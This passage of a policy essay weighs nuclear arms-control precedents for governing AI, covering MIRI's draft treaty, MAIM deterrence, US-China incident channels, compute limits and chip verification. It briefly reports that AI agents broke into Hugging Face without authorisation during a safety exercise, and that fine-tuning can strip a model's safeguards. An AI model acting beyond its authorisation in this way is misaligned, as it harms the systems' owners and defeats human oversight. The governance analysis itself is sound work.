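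Hatz reports that critics expect any club of advanced states to deepen global inequality, a complaint that many governments also make about the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

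### A halt to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop the most advanced AI work. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Two months later their colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

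Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and let inspectors monitor it. At the speed in the example above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, which is why the draft can leave smaller clusters unmonitored. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and it would let members act against a violator by sabotage or, as a last resort, by force.

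The draft treaty would be an extremely deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' terms. New START let both militaries keep most of what they wanted, while the draft would stop the leading AI companies from doing their main work. It resembles the failed Baruch Plan more than any other nuclear proposal. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Deterrence without a treaty

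Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, look to deterrence instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name adapted from mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could spy on the project, quietly corrupt the training, attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Governments that expect this response have little to gain from racing ahead.

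Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would rely on threats of attack and would need no treaty, so its support from the nuclear record comes from deterrence, the main alternative to law as an explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. But nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government would attack first to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor at Al-Kibar and the 2025 attacks on Iran are closer precedents than the American–Soviet stand-off. Neither Syria nor Iran had been deterred from building the facilities that their enemies bombed.

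| Proposal | Nuclear model | What would restrain AI | Claim about the past that it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agency | IAEA | Inspections and tests above a threshold | Inspectors detect or deter cheating |
| Limits on compute | Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium | Registers of chips and limits on training | Control of a scarce input slows the spread of a technology |
| Chips for Peace | Atoms for Peace | Supply of chips to states that accept the rules | States accept limits in return for technology |
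| NPT+ | NPT | Few states with advanced AI, and norms on its use | Agreed rules can limit both spread and use |
| Draft halt to superintelligence | Arms control with inspections | A ban on large training runs | Rivals can verify deep limits and will enforce them |
| MAIM | Mutual assured destruction | Threats of sabotage and attack | Fear of attack restrains rivals |

Of the six proposals, only NPT+ depends on the claim that rules have restrained the use of a weapon. The case for the other five could hold even if law had done nothing to prevent nuclear war.

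### Nuclear precedents in public debate

The most prominent appeals of 2026 asked for ways to slow AI down. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. A government could accept either request without taking a view on why nuclear war has not happened.

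People who cite nuclear history in this debate often have one precedent in mind, and the 1963 hotline is a favourite. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes Chinese leaders' interest in "a red phone for AI in case of emergencies". Like the original, an AI hotline would not limit what either side could do and could only help them avoid a misunderstanding.

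After interviewing arms control negotiators, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, did not expect a treaty between the United States and China. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that nobody yet has the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence. The brothers expect the two presidents to act only after a disaster, an "AI Chernobyl".

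The Senate blocked SALT II and the CTBT, but a formal treaty is not the only option. Congress approved the SALT I interim agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. The comparison with Chernobyl also involves law as well as fear. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to give prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. This convention is a better legal precedent for reporting AI accidents than any nuclear weapons treaty.

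### Where talks on AI stand

The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves out national defence. Talks between the United States and China are closer to arms control but have so far produced no binding limits.

Talks between the United States and China on AI began with a summit near San Francisco in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The Soviet Union reacted to the Baruch Plan in much the same way.

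In November 2024 the two governments nevertheless agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording would allow AI to analyse warnings or recommend targets as long as a person made the final decision. Press reports often describe the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

The talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic's model Mythos, which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments. On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. American negotiators kept export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.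 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side. They match closely, except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, and China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue".

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures include no way to verify or enforce them and are not arms control. It compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps meant to make rivals less secretive and accidents less dangerous. That seems right, and it sets a fair standard for judging them. The channel will be useful if a warning reaches the right people in time, as Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not.

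Much work remains before it could do so. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Recent examples include nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

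Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second phrase could exclude most of the military activity that the first covers. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how either side could prove a violation without a written rule or an agreed definition.

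Trump's position is unclear. He told the other leaders at Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), but after the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, but does not necessarily want a slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", though he would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals.

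The dialogue's next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. But in early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

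Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a return to the treaties of the superpower era as unlikely, but suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on other questions about either technology. The main example of such an agreement so far is the 2024 statement on human control. Trump and Xi will have another chance to add to it in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

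## Whether the conclusion carries over from nuclear weapons to AI

Even if law did keep governments from using nuclear weapons, that would not show that similar law could restrain AI. Nuclear restraint meant that leaders who already had finished weapons chose not to fire them, and the whole world could see that they had not. Millions of people use AI every day, so restraint over AI would have to mean something other than leaving it unused.

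### What would count as non-use

A nuclear missile does almost no harm until someone launches it. An AI system might do harm during training and testing, after release, or when it acts without authorisation, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The decision that matters may therefore come earlier than with a nuclear weapon, and someone other than a head of government may make it.

Among uses of AI, military AI is the closest match to nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. An army can choose not to use such a weapon, just as a government can choose not to launch a missile. But autonomous weapons have no clean record of non-use to preserve. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*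 reports that weapons with some autonomy have already raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The degree of human oversight varies from one weapon to the next. Schelling thought enemies could settle on "no nuclear weapons" because everyone can tell when someone breaks that rule. A rule against killing without human approval lacks that advantage, because a drone strike that a soldier approved looks the same from the ground as one that nobody approved.

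Governments discussed rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The conference settled for two more years of work on an instrument that may or may not be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). As with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, some of the states with the most to give up oppose binding rules. Any protocol that emerges will have their consent, which the nuclear ban never had, but they can use the consensus requirement to keep it weak.

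The 2024 American–Chinese statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is closer to nuclear arms control because it concerns one specific act by a government. Even in this case, outsiders could not easily tell whether the two countries were keeping their word.

A company deciding whether to train a more capable AI model is more like a government deciding whether to build a nuclear weapon than a government deciding whether to use one. The company cannot know exactly what the model will be able to do until it has been trained. If the model could do serious harm during testing, deciding then not to release it would be too late, and the equivalent of not using a nuclear weapon would be not training the model.

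Many more people make decisions about AI than ever controlled nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. As an illustration, if each decision-maker had a 99 per cent chance of holding back in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them held back would be about 91 per cent for nine governments and 61 per cent for fifty companies. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, so fifty is too high a figure for those. The companies' decisions are also not independent, because a company that sees a rival go ahead has more reason to follow.

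On the other hand, a company is much easier to bind by law than a nuclear-armed state. Its government can fine it, withdraw its licence or prosecute its managers, so the enforcement problem that Downs and colleagues described arises only between governments. But governments may not want to use these powers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that both American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be retreating from stricter rules because they feared falling behind.

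Releasing a model for anyone to download has no close counterpart in the record of nuclear non-use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run it, people can copy them without limit. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). A government that has built nuclear weapons can keep choosing not to use them, or can dismantle them, as South Africa did, but a developer can't take back published weights. Non-use would then depend on everyone who has a copy. The nearest nuclear rule is Article I of the NPT, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer their weapons to anyone else.

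### How much the differences matter

Even if negotiators could agree on which decision to restrain, AI might differ too much from nuclear weapons for the same kind of law to work. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such ingredient. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. If they are right, law might still restrain AI, but the nuclear record would be poor evidence that it can.

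They argue in part that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while almost any industry can use AI. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, because a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. But the same AI system that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

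In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay for a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes that the line is a hard one. She writes that governments arrived at it through political, legal and technical negotiation, and that most proliferation crises have been disagreements about where it lies. Iran's enrichment programme is an example.

Her reply shows that the lack of an agreed line today is no reason to give up on finding one for AI. But AI negotiators may not find one that works as well. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and everyone agrees that 90 per cent is closer to a bomb than 4 per cent. The usual substitute in AI is the amount of computation used in training. Baker and colleagues accept that even a limit everyone can verify may not address the danger that worries governments.

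Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas states held most of the dangerous nuclear technology when diplomats wrote the first rules. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned power stations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that governments monitor many other commercial sites continuously. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Commercial incentives are harder to deal with. Horowitz and Kahn observe that AI companies have reason to make their models widely available to profit from them, whereas electricity companies never needed to spread nuclear weapons to make a profit.

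Software is also much easier to copy than uranium. But knowledge of how to build a bomb spread too, and the weapon design that Libya bought was useless without fissile material. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites this as a precedent for keeping research ideas from spreading.

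The comparison fails for a finished model, which is more like a bomb than a design. Training an advanced model may take thousands of chips for months, but someone with the weights can run a copy on far fewer. Controls on chips can slow the training of new models, but they do much less to limit the use of a published or stolen model.

AI also changes faster than treaties do. Röhrlich notes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the non-proliferation system took decades and still has significant gaps. A limit on AI could quickly go out of date. If the computation needed to reach the same capability halved each year, a model that took 10²⁴ operations when governments signed a treaty would take only an eighth of that three years later, and a limit set at 10²⁴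 operations would no longer cover it.

A treaty could let a technical body lower the limit, but that body might act slowly. The IAEA's board took six years after the Gulf War to approve the Additional Protocol. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules on conduct, which last longer because they don't depend on the technology. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulates how American and Soviet (now Russian) ships behave near one another.

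AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Hatz reports that several scholars think the bombing united governments about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that nothing has done the same for AI. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock persuaded leaders to stop the bomb from spreading, since several of them thought nobody could stop it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that radical plans for international control won broad support after the war, but that this support could be "tenuous and cynical".

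The dates support the sceptics' view. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, while the hotline and the Partial Test Ban came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon exploded. Baker and colleagues also cite that crisis and suggest that a near miss with AI might lead rivals to cooperate. But in 1962 both governments understood that they had nearly started a nuclear war. After an AI incident, rival governments could disagree about whether the system was to blame and whether the next incident would be worse.

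Horowitz and Kahn raise another objection, which may be the most serious one for a treaty. Even a single crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so other governments have a definite threshold to watch. AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, as engines did. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an unproven concept. Governments can still set a limit on a gradual scale, as New START did at 1,550 warheads, but no point on the scale is special, so each side has a reason to press for a little more.

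### Hidden chips

AI chips are harder to find than uranium and plutonium because they do not give off radiation. Smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. Whether hidden chips would defeat a treaty depends on how many a government could hide and how many it would need.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a rough upper bound on the number of chips unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million chips produced, outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They could probably trace many of the others too, which would leave around a million, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. The paper describes hiding a cluster of 100,000 top-end chips as difficult but does not rule it out.

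A much smaller cluster could break a strict treaty. At the speed in the earlier example, 10,000 hidden chips would take only about three days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft halt to superintelligence would ban a training run. If the limit were 10²⁶, they would need more than nine months, which would give inspectors, spies and whistleblowers much longer to find them. A strict limit is therefore harder to verify than a loose one, although people who fear superintelligence may want the strict one.

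*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could hide 100,000 chips under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Disguising the data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would focus on tracking chips from the few factories that make them rather than searching for secret buildings. They warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each may be able to train a large model together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites too.

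Finding the chips is only half the task, because inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

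A violator would have to defeat all the verification methods at once. But Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get round the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, if governments are willing to admit inspectors.

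Nuclear safeguards also have serious gaps, as Syria's hidden reactor showed, so it is too strong to say that chips are impossible to verify. But nobody has yet tested the methods for verifying chips on a government determined to cheat, so they have no record of success comparable to that of nuclear safeguards.

### A different lesson from each explanation

The lesson for AI policy also depends on why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. The four explanations can all be partly true, but they support different policies.

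| Explanation of non-use | Lesson for AI | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Negotiate treaties | Governments can define the dangerous act, detect it and make violators pay for it |
| Deterrence | Rely on mutual threats | Rivals can see each other's projects, recognise the dangerous ones in time and respond |
| A norm | Build a stigma against the worst uses | People can easily tell those uses from ordinary ones |
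| Chance | Take little assurance from a quiet record | A disaster could happen without anyone intending it, but is unlikely in any one year |

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, gives three conditions under which rules like the nuclear ones might suit AI: it must pose serious risks of broad harm, need substantial resources to acquire and use, and involve physical assets that governments can monitor. The largest training runs meet at least the last two conditions for now, but a model that anyone can download and run cheaply does not. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to get, Vermeer suggests looking at the rules on genetic engineering instead.

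Governments would need to know about each other's AI projects before they could rely on threats to sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this may require early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in submarines or bunkers. Deterrence would then depend partly on law.

Rivals would also have to recognise danger in time. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an online forum post, argues that people may recognise only in hindsight when an AI became powerful enough to dominate other countries. A government that fears missing that moment has a reason to attack early, much as a leader whose missiles are vulnerable has a reason to strike first. Nuclear weapons might reduce this danger. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even artificial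 general intelligence would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If so, a nuclear-armed country that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack, and would have less reason to bomb its rival's data centres. The threat of nuclear retaliation cannot, however, deter an anonymous person who misuses a downloaded model.

A stigma needs a boundary that people recognise without expert help, and the most likely candidates in AI are narrow. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A stigma against large training runs is harder to imagine, because hardly anyone sees them and many people like using the systems they produce.

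Klyman and Piliero would start with a joint promise by the United States and China to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Their precedent is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking. American officials later accused China of breaking that pledge. Both hacking and covert influence are easy to deny, so a government that breaks such a promise may do little harm to its reputation.

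If nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945 partly by luck, the short record of modern AI should not reassure anyone. By the standard that rules out a constant nuclear risk above 3.6 per cent a year, the four years without an AI catastrophe since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 rule out only a yearly risk above about 53 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, although developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. The absence of a catastrophe is not evidence that the danger is high, either. This lesson carries over to AI more easily than the others because it applies to short records in general and depends little on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

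### Whether the NPT is a better precedent

For people who want to limit who can build the most capable AI, the NPT may be a better guide than the absence of nuclear war. The treaty limited who acquired a technology, which is closer to their goal, and the evidence that it worked is stronger than the evidence that any law prevented the use of nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. A similar treaty on AI might allow the United States and China to continue developing the most capable systems while other countries agreed not to. It could reduce the danger that a terrorist group or a hostile government would misuse such a system, but it would do nothing to prevent an accident at an American or Chinese company.

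The timing of the NPT is also discouraging for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues think mutual vulnerability made the treaty possible, but that vulnerability came only after the American nuclear monopoly ended, and the treaty opened for signature twenty-three years after Hiroshima. According to Hatz, they also conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. If AI follows the same pattern, a treaty will be hardest to negotiate while one country is clearly ahead, and by the time the rivals are equal, both may have built the systems the treaty was supposed to prevent.

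Most governments gave up little by joining the NPT, because they did not want the bomb and could keep their reactors. Few governments are likely to see advanced AI the same way, because a country that gave it up might lose medical research, industrial productivity and conventional military strength as well as a dangerous weapon. A treaty that let only the leading states keep advanced AI would therefore have to offer the other members much more than the NPT did. Those members would also have to trust the leading states to deliver it, and the NPT's record on disarmament gives them little reason to do so.

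Giving up AI would also be harder to prove. Inspectors could check South Africa's records against its remaining uranium, but a government that deleted a model would have no similar way to prove that it had kept no copy.

Röhrlich observes that governments built the non-proliferation system from the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. What they accept for AI will probably depend on whether the leading powers come to feel vulnerable to the same danger. One such danger may be AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic's Mythos has alarmed both Washington and Beijing, and both countries rely on computer systems that such a model could help someone break into. If each government fears others having these models more than it values the gains from spreading its own, the two will have a common interest like the one behind the NPT. So far that alarm has not led them to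 agree on limits for themselves or anyone else.
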